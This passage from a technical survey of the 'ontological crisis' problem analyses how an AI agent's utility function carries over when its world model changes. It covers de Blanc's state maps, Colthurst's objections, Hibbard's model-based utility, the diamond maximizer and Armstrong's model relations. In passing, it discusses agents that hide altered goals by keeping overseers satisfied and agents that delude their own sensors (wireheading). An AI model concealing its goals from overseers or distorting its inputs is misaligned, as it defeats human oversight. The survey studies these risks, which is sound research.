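If we start at the right end and move left instead, new cell 5 maps to old cell 4, new cell 4 to old cell 3, new cell 3 to old cell 2, and new cell 2 to old cell 1, where the contradiction appears. So the middle cell of the new corridor, cell 3, maps to old cell 3 if we count from the left but to old cell 2 if we count from the right.

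### What the search found

De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the result until no small change does. This can stop at a local optimum, a pair of maps that is better than all similar pairs but worse than some quite different one. A linear program could find φ alone without this risk, but de Blanc's objective multiplies entries of φ by entries of φ^-1, so it is not linear.

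The program found several local optima. This was the best φ after ten runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

And this was the φ^-1 that went with it:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
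| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(Some columns add up to 0.999 because of rounding.)

φ sends each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, and each cell beside an end to the old cell beside that end. It divides the middle cell almost equally between old cells 2 and 3, which is a compromise between counting from the left and counting from the right.

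With the sensor terms described in the text, this pair scores about 6.88. A symmetrical pair does slightly better, scoring 6.79 when φ divides the middle cell exactly in half and φ^-1 sends each inner old cell to the new cell beside the same end with probability 0.71 and to the middle with probability 0.29. The search therefore probably stopped a little early, leaving a 0.014 chance that φ^-1 sends old cell 2 to the left end. This makes no practical difference, since it occurs only in φ^-1.

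De Blanc observes that φφ^-1 and φ^-1φ are both close to the identity matrix, so that an agent can translate a state to the other model and back and "nearly recover" it. This is true of the old cells. They return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. (The paper also prints 0.137 as the probability that old cell 3 returns as old cell 1, but this must be a misprint. It makes the column add up to 1.136, and multiplying the two matrices gives 0.001.)

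This is less true of the new cells, which return to themselves with probabilities 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. The middle cell is more likely to return to each of its neighbours than to itself.

### How well the models simulate each other

We can test the matrices further by using the old model to predict moves in the new corridor. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 2 to new cell 3. φ maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, and moving right in the old model leads to old cell 3. φ^-1 then gives new cell 4 a probability of 0.72 and new cell 3 a probability of 0.28, so the simulation will most likely put the agent one cell too far right.

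Here is the probability that the simulation gives to the correct next cell in each case:

| Starting cell | After moving right | After moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.72 |

These predictions are poor for a corridor in which every move is deterministic. Some of the error comes from φ^-1, which the carried-over utility doesn't use. To judge φ alone, we can use the error ε from the previous section, which is the largest total variation distance between the distribution we get by acting and then translating and the one we get by translating and then acting.

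This is about 0.5. If the agent moves right from new cell 2 and then translates, it gets an even mixture of old cells 2 and 3, but if it translates first and then moves right, it gets old cell 3 for certain.

A longer search would not have helped. Suppose φ preserves observations, so that it sends new cells 2, 3 and 4 only to old cells 2 and 3. Let q be the share of new cell 3 that φ sends to old cell 3.

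- Moving right from new cell 2 leads to the middle cell, of which only the share q is in old cell 3. Translating first and then moving right leads only to old cells 3 and 4. The two distributions can overlap by at most q, so the error is at least 1 − q.
- Moving right from the middle cell leads to new cell 4, which φ sends to old cells 2 and 3. Translating first and then moving right gives old cell 3 with probability 1 − q and old cell 4 with probability q. The overlap is at most 1 − q, so the error is at least q.

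One of these errors must be at least 0.5, whatever q is.

When ε is 0.5, the kε bound on the change in a plan's expected utility reaches the whole range of U after two steps, so it no longer limits the change. The actual change can also cover the whole range. If the agent starts at the left end, the plan "move right three times" is worth 1 in the old model and 0 in the new one, where it leaves the agent in cell 4.

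A measure that accounts for distance is more informative. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a similar bound for the Kantorovich distance, in which a model's one-step error adds up over n steps and may also grow or shrink by a constant factor at each step. In the corridor this factor is 1, because making the same move from two cells never leads to cells that are further apart. The one-step error of φ is half a cell, so after n moves the translated prediction is off by at most n/2 cells on average. After three moves right from the left end it is off by exactly one cell, within the bound of 1.5. That error is small for an agent that wants to be roughly on the right, but it can be the difference between a utility of 0 and 1 for an agent that cares only about the last cell.

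### Why the goal survives

Even so, de Blanc gets the result he hoped for. The carried-over utility is 1 in new cell 5 and 0 in every other cell, so an agent that makes a new plan will move right four times instead of three.

The method gets this result from the sensors. Old cell 4 is the only old cell where the agent sees the right end. If φ sent part of new cell 3 to old cell 4, the agent would expect some probability of seeing the right end from the middle of the corridor, which would add to the error in the sensor terms. If φ sent any of new cell 5 elsewhere, the agent would not be certain of seeing the right end when it was there. Any map that preserves observations must therefore give new cell 5 a utility of 1 and every other new cell a utility of 0. φ translates the transitions badly, but this doesn't affect the result because the transitions don't contribute to it.

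This makes the corridor an easy test. The agent could have had the same goal without any utilities on states, by valuing the sight of the right end. De Blanc wanted a method for agents that care about more than their percepts, and testing such a method requires a goal that the sensors don't identify.

Suppose the agent wants to stand in the third cell of the old corridor. The sensors can't distinguish it from the second cell, since the agent sees neither end in both. U is now 1 in old cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, so the carried-over utility is the third row of φ:

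| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried-over utility | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent will go to new cell 4. If it wanted to stand in the second cell instead, the carried-over utility would be the second row, and it would still go to cell 2.

Old cell 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor no cell is both, and de Blanc's method gives the higher utility to the cell that is one step from the right end. Whether this is correct depends on why the agent wanted to be in old cell 3. Perhaps that cell has an electric socket that the agent can use but can't see. The socket is in new cell 4 if the cell that the old model left out is to the left of the socket, and in new cell 3 if the left-out cell is to the right. Neither model contains this information, so the agent could go to the wrong cell even if the search had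 worked perfectly.

The method works better for goals that vary gradually along the corridor. If the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones are 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The agent still prefers every cell to the one on its left, and the middle cell gets a sensible value because φ divides it between two old cells.

### Why φ divides the middle cell

φ could have sent the middle cell entirely to old cell 2 or entirely to old cell 3. The method avoids this because of the way it measures error. A reader in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why he had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence in particular, which the paper doesn't explain.

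D(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that is possible under P. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) therefore describes minimising it as "zero avoiding", because the approximation Q has to give some probability to everything that can happen under the true distribution P. Language models are trained by minimising this divergence from their training text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they must therefore give some probability to every sequence in that text, and that they can't do so without also giving some to similar sequences.

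Each move in the corridor has only one possible result, so the divergence for each move is −ln q, where q is the probability that the simulation assigns to the correct next cell. The divergence is 0 if q is 1, 0.33 if q is 0.72 and 1.27 if q is 0.28. It grows without limit as q approaches 0.

Now suppose that φ^-1 sends each old cell to a single new cell. There are only four old cells, so φ^-1 never produces at least one of the five new cells. But the agent can reach every new cell from a neighbour. The simulation therefore gives a probability of 0 to the correct result of a move into the missing cell, and the total is infinite. To keep the total finite, φ^-1 must spread the probability for at least one old cell over several new cells, whatever φ is.

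φ itself is allowed not to hedge, but this raises the total. Suppose it sends the middle cell entirely to old cell 2. Moving left from the middle leads to new cell 2. In the simulation, moving left from old cell 2 leads to old cell 1, so φ^-1 must give new cell 2 a share of old cell 1 if the total is to remain finite. That makes the simulation worse at the left end, where it would otherwise have been perfect. The best total with this φ is 7.27, compared with 6.79 when φ divides the middle cell in half.

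The result would have been different if de Blanc had added up total variation distances. The error for each move would then be 1 − q, which can't exceed 1, so the total could stay low even with a few moves completely wrong. Let φ again send the middle cell to old cell 2, and φ^-1 send the four old cells to new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5. Of the eighteen moves in the two models, this pair gets four completely wrong and the rest exactly right, for a total of 4. The pair that de Blanc found totals about 4.6 by the same measure, so it is now worse. Sending the middle cell to old cell 3 instead also gives a total of 4.

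This choice doesn't affect an agent that wants to be at the right end, but it affects one that wants to be in the third cell. With de Blanc's φ, the middle cell has a utility of about 0.5. With the two maps that don't hedge, which are tied, its utility is 0 or 1. If it is 1, the agent has no reason to move from the middle to cell 4. So choosing how to measure error also decides what the agent wants, and the old utility function gives no guidance on that choice.

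The order of the two distributions also matters. With the true distribution second, the divergence is infinite whenever the simulation gives any probability to a cell that the move can't lead to. A finite score would require every simulated move in the corridor to be exactly right, which is impossible. Moving right leads to four different cells in the new model (2, 3, 4 and 5) but only three in the old one, and φ^-1 can't turn three old cells, or mixtures of them, into four different certainties. Every pair of maps would score infinity, so the search couldn't rank them. De Blanc's order at least gives finite scores that differ between pairs.

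### The limits de Blanc states

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he means it as a starting point. It works only for models with finitely many states, and he acknowledges it isn't practical for large ones. In the corridor example, φ and φ^-1 have 40 entries between them. If each model described the world with thirty yes-or-no facts, it would have about a billion states, and the two maps would have about two billion billion entries. De Blanc suggests that others look for efficient ways to map larger models that have some internal structure.

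He also leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. If the corridor agent received a camera that could read numbers on the floor, A_1 would have rows for observations that don't exist in A_0, and the method couldn't compare the two matrices. Changing the length of a time step causes a similar problem. If each step in the new model lasted half as long, one old move would correspond to two new ones, but the formula compares moves one for one. Models with continuous states, such as an exact position in the corridor, would need a different method of comparison.

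De Blanc adds two questions he considers philosophical. His approach separates an agent's uncertainty about which model is right from its uncertainty about which state the world is in. He suggests we might remove this distinction by giving the agent a single large model with utilities for only some states, and having it generalise to the rest. He also asks how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes, since the answer might help people build an agent that pursues human values.

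## Objections and other proposals, 2011 to 2016

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion of de Blanc's paper, one reader thought the search for an algorithm seemed "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing a world model and upgrading to a better one raised too many hard philosophical problems. The corridor example partly supports this objection. Two ways of measuring error gave different goals to the agent that wanted to be in the third cell, and nothing in either model showed which was right. But the philosophical problem could not have been narrowed to such a specific question without an algorithm.

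The reader who questioned the Kullback-Leibler divergence also worried that an agent might change its models erratically because the measure isn't symmetric. But de Blanc's total is symmetric, because exchanging the two models, and the two maps with them, only reorders its terms. De Blanc also always translates utilities from the programmer's original model, which avoids the errors that could build up if an agent translated them from each model to the next.

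### Does a new theory bring its own map?

In a 2013 post listed in LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, Thomas Colthurst raised two objections. The one he considered minor was that an agent shouldn't need to search for φ, because the evidence that leads it to a new theory will usually suggest how the two theories correspond. His example is special relativity, which ruled out relative velocities above the speed of light but also explained how to combine velocities and how to calculate them from accelerations.

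Relativity suggests more than one map from new states to old ones. Suppose an agent believes Newton's physics and likes speed, so that U(v) = v. One natural map sends each new velocity to the same old velocity, which preserves the reading of a roadside speed camera. Another sends v to c·artanh(v/c), the speed the agent would have calculated in the old model by adding up its accelerometer readings. This map preserves the way velocities combine. In the new model, an agent that gains 0.5c twice reaches only 0.8c. The second map sends 0.5c to 0.55c and 0.8c to 1.10c, so two equal gains produce twice the speed of one, as in Newton's physics.

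The maps almost agree at everyday speeds, and both rank higher speeds above lower ones. But they can lead to different decisions if the agent must choose between 0.9c for certain and a gamble with an equal chance of 0.5c or 0.99c. With the first map, the agent prefers the certain speed, worth 0.9c, to the gamble, worth 0.75c on average. With the second, it prefers the gamble, worth 1.60c on average, to the certain speed, worth 1.47c. The theory has narrowed the choice of φ to two good candidates, but the agent's decision still depends on which one it uses.

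### The staircase

Colthurst's larger objection is that even with the right φ, U∘φ is probably not what the agent wants. Suppose the world is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the agent wants to reach the far end, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that the line really has a hundred positions, 0 to 99. The obvious φ drops the last digit, so U∘φ is 0 for the first ten positions, 1 for the next ten, and so on up to 9.

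This utility function rises by one unit every ten positions, which makes the agent behave oddly. At position 80, an agent that plans nine steps ahead has no reason to move, but at 89 a single step gains it a whole unit. Given a choice between position 89 for certain and an equal chance of 80 or 90, it takes the gamble, because the expected utility is 8.5 instead of 8, even though the average position is four places further back. Once it reaches 90, it has no reason to go on to the end. Colthurst thinks the agent should have a smooth utility function such as x/10.

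One reply is that de Blanc allows φ to be stochastic, so it can divide a new position between two old ones. For example, φ could send position 16 to old position 1 with probability 6/11 and to old position 2 with probability 5/11, which gives a utility of 16/11. If it treats the other positions in the same way, the carried-over utility is x/11 everywhere, and the agent makes the same choices as it would with x/10. (It can't be x/10 itself, because that would give position 99 a utility of 9.9, and no average of the old utilities can exceed 9.)

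A stochastic φ can therefore smooth the steps, but de Blanc's method won't always produce one that does. In the corridor, it gave the middle cell an intermediate utility because the agent couldn't see which of the two inner cells it was in. Suppose instead that the agent on the line has a sensor that reports its old position exactly, which is the first digit of its two-digit position in the new model. Any map that preserves observations must then drop the last digit, so the utility function is a staircase again.

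### A prior over utility functions

Colthurst proposes keeping the simple φ and replacing U∘φ. The designer gives the agent a prior over all possible utility functions on the new states. The agent then chooses the most probable function that meets one constraint. For each old state, the function's average over all the new states that φ maps to it must equal the old state's utility.

His suggestion of x/10 doesn't quite meet this constraint. Positions 10 to 19 should average 1, but their average under x/10 is 1.45, and every other group of ten is also too high by 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from every utility fixes this without affecting the agent's choices, because shifting every utility by the same amount doesn't change which action has the highest expected utility.

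The constraint allows much more than smoothing. In the three-state room, where the old state "warm" had a utility of 1, the states "fast air" and "fast throughout" only have to average 1. They could have utilities of 1.5 and 0.5, which would suit an agent that likes warm air but not warm walls. Unlike U∘φ, Colthurst's method therefore lets an agent learn that it cares about only part of an old category.

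However, an exact map no longer guarantees that old plans keep their ranking. In the old model, heating a cold room once is worth 0.8 and heating it twice is worth 0.96. With the new utilities, heating once leads to fast air with probability 0.5 and fast throughout with probability 0.3, and is worth 0.90. Heating twice leads to the same states with probabilities 0.30 and 0.66, and is worth 0.78, because it warms the walls. The constraint counts both fast states equally, however likely a plan is to lead to each.

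So the prior has to do most of the work. Colthurst says it should express "meta-preferences", which are preferences about what utility function to have, and suggests three:

- **Smoothness.** If an action is likely to take the agent from one state to another, the two should have similar utilities.
- **Symmetry.** If exchanging some states makes no difference to how actions work, it should make no difference to utility either.
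- **Simplicity.** A short, fast computer program should be able to calculate the utilities.

Smoothness and symmetry refer to the structure of the new model, but they add assumptions about value that the structure doesn't contain. The transitions show which states are neighbours, but they don't imply that an agent should value neighbours alike. On the line, smoothness favours a utility function that changes gradually over one that changes in steps. In the ring of four cells with the invisible lamp, symmetry favours ignoring the lamp, because exchanging "on" and "off" changes nothing else. Neither criterion can choose between the four rotations, which are equally smooth and symmetric, and simplicity could separate them only through the arbitrary numbering of the cells. Colthurst needs the right φ before he starts.

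He also gives a case in which φ helps little. A designer makes a robot risk-averse about some resource, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much. The robot then discovers a second resource, which its old model didn't include. A map that ignores the second resource makes the robot indifferent to it. Colthurst thinks there is no predetermined answer to whether the robot should be risk-averse about the second resource too, and that the robot needs either suitable meta-preferences or knowledge of how far one resource can replace the other.

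### How badly a translation can fail

Stuart Armstrong considered de Blanc's approach sensible, and in 2011 he asked what would happen if such an approach failed. (He later developed a formal account of how models relate.) In his example, an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time discovers relativity, in which moving clocks run slow. Depending on how it reinterprets "time", it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move at all. He graded the possible outcomes by how dangerous they would be to people:

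| Outcome of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utilities are scrambled and it can't influence them | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its utilities are scrambled but it can influence them | People may notice the change | Very high |
| Its old utilities survive with a lot of noise | Hard to notice | Maximal |
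| Its old utilities survive with a little noise | Some safety precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong considers a moderately bad translation of the utility function more dangerous than a terrible one, because people would find the moderate error harder to recognise. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an intelligent agent with completely alien goals would be just as hard to detect, since it would also see the advantage of keeping its overseers happy.

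Commenters also doubted the "low" rating. Armstrong expected an agent that couldn't influence its utility to do nothing. One commenter thought it would more probably gather resources to find out whether it had any influence, or act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which it did. Armstrong replied that he meant agents for which influence was impossible, not just difficult. But even then, expected utility theory doesn't determine what an agent does when all its actions are equally good. Another commenter suggested that lower-level parts of the agent, such as a program that manages its memory, might keep pursuing their own objectives. The agent with the equal blend of red and green lights is indifferent between its actions, but we can't infer from this that it will stay still.

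### The agent that never leaves its old model

A commenter on Armstrong's post questioned whether an ontological crisis would happen. If designers give an agent a prior and a utility function over the same set of possible worlds, it can never believe in a world outside that set. It will either become more and more confused or, if the set is rich enough, model its new observations using the things those worlds contain. Its utility function still applies, but may no longer refer to anything its designers cared about.

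The diamond-maximiser that explained quantum experiments by imagining a huge classical computer is an agent of this kind. According to LessWrong, such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but considers every universe made of quarks equally good, because only universes with fundamental carbon atoms affect either agent's choices.

This example also creates a problem for state maps. Suppose the old model is large enough to contain the imaginary computer. Then we can map each state of the quantum universe to the classical state in which the computer is simulating it, with random numbers in the computer's memory to determine future quantum events. This map preserves transitions and observations, so it is exact. But a simulated diamond contains no classical carbon, so the carried-over utility function doesn't count any diamond in the quantum universe.

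The sensible map, which sends six-proton nuclei to carbon atoms, has errors wherever classical physics makes wrong predictions. An agent that only minimised error would therefore prefer to map the new states onto a computer in the old model that simulates the new physics. The better an old model is at simulating other worlds, the weaker the evidence an exact map provides that the agent has kept its goal.

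### Looking for what the designer described

An agent could have a description of what it should value and search whatever model it learns for something that fits, instead of translating utilities from an old model. Ring and Orseau had argued that an agent that maximises its reward signal would use a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets it choose its own observations. Hibbard (2012) proposed the description-based approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* to give agents a reason not to use the box, rather than to deal with changes of model.

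His agent works in three steps:

1. During a training period, it looks for the program that best explains its history of actions and observations, giving preference to shorter programs.
2. A matching procedure searches this program for structures that fit the designer's specification.
3. The agent calculates utility from the states of those structures. If it can't observe them, it averages over their possible states, weighted by probability.

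Hibbard demonstrates this with a world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v but not r, and it can overwrite what it sees. Its utility is specified as 1 whenever one of its outputs equals "the environment variable that is not observed".

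The agent's observations usually repeat in a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few for that cycle, so there must be a third variable. Hibbard's program tested 1,458 candidate models of the simplest possible form, and only the true rules fitted. The specification now matches r. Since r always equals the previous s, an agent that keeps watching can match r every time. If it overwrote its observations, the one-per-cent reversals would accumulate until it was only guessing and was right half the time, so it does not overwrite them.

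This protection has limits. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it gains nothing by keeping its senses intact. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also finds no incentive for self-delusion in agents whose utility depends only on a part of the world's state that excludes any distortion of their senses. It adds that Hibbard considers his own proposal different in spirit. An agent whose utility function is defined on states can still prefer delusion if the function assigns utility to the distorted reward signal itself.

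A specification doesn't belong to any one model, so an agent whose model changes can run the matching procedure again after each change. A specification can also contain the reason for a goal, which a table of utilities leaves out. If the agent that wanted to be in the third cell of the corridor had the specification "the cell with the electric socket", it could find the right cell in any new model that included the socket.

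The designer has to know enough about the world to write a specification that will fit. Hibbard says this is possible for the physical world, where we know something about things such as people and businesses, but impossible if we know nothing. He suggests that specifications could include text, images or sounds, and assumes that someone else will supply the algorithm that matches them to a learned model. Even in his small world, if a better model had two unobserved variables, the agent would find two matches and have no way to choose between them.

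### Finding the diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015) takes up the difficulty of matching in *Diamond maximizer*, where he asks for a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it had almost unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because we can define it precisely, so any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

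Yudkowsky anticipates some of the earlier puzzles. He allows a carbon atom to have any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. He defines time as the interval that relativity assigns to each atom's own path, so his agent, unlike Armstrong's, doesn't have to decide whose clock to use. But Yudkowsky could settle these points because he already knew about neutrons and relativity, and a designer can't do the same for discoveries nobody has made.

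LessWrong's article on ontology identification distinguishes two things the designer might not know: what diamonds are ultimately made of, and how the agent's model represents them. The second can be a problem even if the physics is right. AIXI's hypotheses, for example, are arbitrary computer programs, and we know only what their outputs mean. A program might predict the webcam's pictures well by simulating an alien civilisation that is trying to predict them. To find the diamonds in that program, we would have to find the aliens and work out what they were thinking. De Blanc's models have labelled tables of states and transitions, so he doesn't face the second problem in the same form.

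The article suggests restricting the agent to models in a language that people can search, while keeping the language rich enough to describe any world. A search program could then look for diamonds in two ways:

- **By description.** It could look for objects made of six things of one kind and six of another, each bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. The program wouldn't need to know the model's own name for carbon.
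- **By cause.** It could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This works only if the model represents causes, as a network of variables that influence each other does.

Either search could find several candidates or be misled. The model might use its network only to simulate some other program, in which case the diamonds would be hidden again. The article attributes a stranger objection to the search for causes to Paul Christiano. If an advanced civilisation decided to simulate many copies of the agent, that civilisation might be the most probable cause of the agent's pictures. The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would first have to find the programmers in its model. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could leave it unable to identify them.

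An agent may need to carry its utility function to a new world model even without new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might at any time discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, also thinks progress will require a better understanding of models with several levels.

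Soares considers an agent that learns its goal from examples. Programmers label possible outcomes by how much diamond they contain, using a tool that finds atoms in the agent's first model. When the agent moves to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds no atoms. Soares suggests that the agent could infer what the programmers had been labelling just as it infers the rest of the world from its observations, and could reinterpret the labels if it later found a better model. He considers this promising but far from ready to formalise.

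The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, describes the choice this creates between labeling parts of a model and labeling observations. Labels on parts of a model may become useless when the model changes. Labels on observations survive, but the agent has to learn which objects they refer to. The agenda also raises the question of which kinds of world model would make it possible to identify the agent's goals. De Blanc took both models as given, but designers considering this question could choose the kind of model an agent can learn.

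### When nothing matches

Suppose an agent wants a room to be haunted, and its new model has no ghosts. In the old model, a haunted room would have rattled, but the new model predicts silence. A state map that preserves observations must therefore send every new state to "not haunted". Every new state then has the same utility, so the agent is indifferent between them. The map may be exact, so its error would not show that the goal has disappeared. Colthurst's constraint requires only that the average utility of the new states equal that of a room without ghosts, and a prior that favours smoothness would give every new state that value.

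An agent that searches for a match to a specification can at least tell when it has found none. Hibbard says that his agent may then fail, or keep learning in the hope of finding one. Soares describes another result, in which the agent still gives a tiny probability to its old theory. It is indifferent between all outcomes in the theory it mainly believes, so that tiny probability determines everything it does. For example, an agent that thinks there is one chance in a million that ghosts exist would devote itself entirely to that chance.

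This may be reasonable for an agent that only wants ghosts, but it is a mistake for one that wants diamonds, because the world still contains diamonds. An agent can't tell the two cases apart if it only checks whether the old word appears among the new theory's basic objects. A state map can distinguish them by behaviour, since six-proton nuclei bond much as the old model said carbon atoms would, and nothing in the new model behaves like a ghost. A specification can distinguish them only if the designer has chosen terms that still have a meaning in the new model. "An indivisible carbon atom bonded to four others" would fail as soon as the agent learned about protons, while "whatever caused these pictures of diamonds" might still identify diamonds correctly.

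## Armstrong's relations between models, 2020 to 2022

A state map gives every new state exactly one image, or one fixed mixture of images. This is awkward for the agent that believed in two rooms and then learned of a single room with two doors, because both old states match the new one equally well. From 2020 to 2022, Stuart Armstrong worked on replacing the state map with a relation, which is a list of links between old states and new ones. A state in either model can have one link, several or none.

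Armstrong wanted to compare each imperfect model directly with the next. He thought researchers too often compared every model with an ideal one that already contains all possible worlds. AIXI, for example, moves from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. Its algorithm does not flag this shift as one that might break a goal.

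### Features, worlds and weights

Armstrong defines relations between what he calls generalised models. Each model has a set of features, and each feature has a name and a set of values it can take, such as "temperature" and the positive numbers. A world assigns a value to every feature. The model also has a function Q that gives each world a weight, which we can read as its probability, although the weights need not add up to 1.

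His example is a gas whose pressure P and volume V are whole numbers from 1 to 4, with temperature T = PV. Q assigns a weight of 1/16 to each of the sixteen worlds that obey this law and 0 to all others. If the agent learns that the temperature is 4, three worlds remain, each with probability 1/3. If it also learns that the pressure is 2, the volume must be 2. The weights therefore encode the gas law, although the model contains no equation.

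De Blanc's models have a separate transition matrix for each action, while generalised models have no transition matrices. A feature can refer to a time, as in "pressure at noon", so a world can be a whole history. But if the agent's actions are among the features, Q must also assign them probabilities. Under Armstrong's first definition, a model could omit these probabilities and include only conditional ones, such as the chance of a result given an action, but his later theorems assume a weight for every world.

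### When a relation is a morphism

A relation r can link anything to anything, so it needs a condition that ties it to the weights. Write r(E_0) for all the new worlds linked to a set E_0 of old ones, and r^-1(E_1) for all the old worlds linked to a set E_1 of new ones. Armstrong, in *Generalised” models*, calls r a morphism, the mathematicians' word for a structure-preserving link between two objects, if for all such sets

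Q_0(E_0) ≤ Q_1(r(E_0)) and Q_1(E_1) ≤ Q_0(r^-1(E_1)).

Intuitively, probability flows along the links, so any probability that leaves E_0 must arrive somewhere in r(E_0), which may also receive probability from elsewhere.

The inequalities have to hold for sets of worlds as well as for single worlds. Suppose there are three old worlds and three new ones, all with weight 1/3. Two of the old worlds are linked only to the first new world, and the third is linked to the other two new worlds. Each world satisfies the inequalities on its own. But the first two old worlds have a combined weight of 2/3, and the only new world they are linked to has weight 1/3, so the inequality fails for that pair.

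Four simple changes of model show what the condition allows. Assume that every world has a positive weight.

| Change | Links | Is it a morphism? |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Several old worlds to one new world | Yes, if the new weight is the sum of the old ones |
| Refinement | One old world to several new worlds | Yes, if the new weights add up to the old one |
| Inclusion | Each old world to its copy, with extra new worlds | No, because the extra worlds receive nothing |
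| Restriction | Some old worlds to their copies, the rest to nothing | No, because the dropped worlds' weight has nowhere to go |

Splitting "warm" into "fast air" and "fast throughout" in the warm room example was a refinement, while finding that two rooms were actually one was a coarsening.

Scientists rarely replace a theory with one that matches it this neatly. Newton's physics and relativity roughly agree at low speeds, and where they differ, relativity is more accurate. Armstrong therefore set out weaker and stronger conditions:

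- Any relation at all, with no condition on the weights.
- **Q-relational:** every old world with positive weight has a link to at least one new world with positive weight.
- **Q-functional:** it has a link to exactly one such world.
- **Q-birelational:** r is Q-relational in both directions.
- **Q-preserving:** r satisfies the two inequalities above.
- **Q-isomorphic:** r is Q-preserving, and Q-functional in both directions. This pairs off the worlds that have positive weight, and the two worlds in each pair have equal weights.

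A Q-preserving relation is always Q-birelational but not always Q-functional. If two successive changes of model both meet the same one of these conditions, the combined change meets it too. Each condition therefore defines a category, which is a collection of objects joined by links that can be combined in sequence.

When an agent that wants a haunted room stops believing in ghosts, the relation between its old and new models fails even the first test. If the old model gave ghosts any probability, the haunted room has positive weight but no link to a state in the new model, so the relation isn't Q-relational. As we saw, a state map for the same agent could be exact, and its error didn't show that the goal had disappeared.

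### Probability flowing along links

Armstrong proves that when r is Q-preserving, the two models are partial views of a single underlying model. This model has the features of both, and its worlds are pairs (w_0, w_1) of an old and a new world. Its weight function Q_r is positive only on linked pairs. Adding up Q_r over all the pairs that contain a given world, old or new, gives that world's weight in its original model. We can read Q_r(w_0, w_1) as the probability that flows from w_0 to w_1.

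The proof shows how to find such a flow. We first send each old world's weight along any one of its links. If some new world X then has too much, we look at the old worlds that supply it and the other new worlds they link to. We then look at the old worlds that supply those, and continue until the search finds nothing new. The new worlds found receive weight only from the old worlds found, so by the first inequality they receive no more in total than they should hold. Since X has too much, another of them must have too little, and we can shift some weight from X to it along the chain that connects them. Any flow with a mismatch can be improved in this way, so the best possible flow has no mismatch.

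The theorem guarantees a flow, but there may be many. Armstrong points this out and does not use the flow to carry utilities over. If we do, each new world gets the average utility of the old worlds that supply it, weighted by how much each supplies:

U_1(w_1) = Σ Q_r(w_0, w_1) · U(w_0) / Q_1(w_1).

Take the sealed box again, which holds a red or a green ball in the old model and ball A or ball B in the new one, each with probability 0.5. Red is worth 1 and green 0. Nothing rules out any pairing, so both old worlds have links to both new ones. Here are three of the possible flows:

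| Red to A | Red to B | Green to A | Green to B | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three are consistent with the same relation and weights. If the agent could choose which ball to keep, it would take A in the first case and B in the second, and have no preference in the third. The average utility over both new worlds is 0.5 in every case, because no flow changes the overall average. An exact state map also preserves the expected utility of each fixed sequence of actions.

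In the ring of four cells, there was a choice between exact maps because the old model had a symmetry. Here the agent's preference can go either way even though no two worlds in the same model are alike. Suppose red has probability 0.6, green 0.4, ball A 0.7 and ball B 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.6 of the probability can flow from red to A. If 0.3 flows, A is worth 0.43 and B is worth 1, so the agent prefers B. If 0.6 flows, A is worth 0.86 and B is worth 0, so it prefers A.

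The flow is always unique if the links contain no closed loop. In a pure refinement, each new world is linked to only one old world, so it gets all its weight, and therefore its utility, from that world. An unhedged φ already covered this case. A pure coarsening also has a unique flow, but oddly, the new world's utility depends on the agent's earlier beliefs as well as on the old utilities. If the agent gave probability 0.9 to being in the good room and 0.1 to being in the bad one, the single room that replaces them is worth 0.9. With the probabilities reversed, it would be worth 0.1, even though the utility of each original room is unchanged.

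### Measuring a crisis

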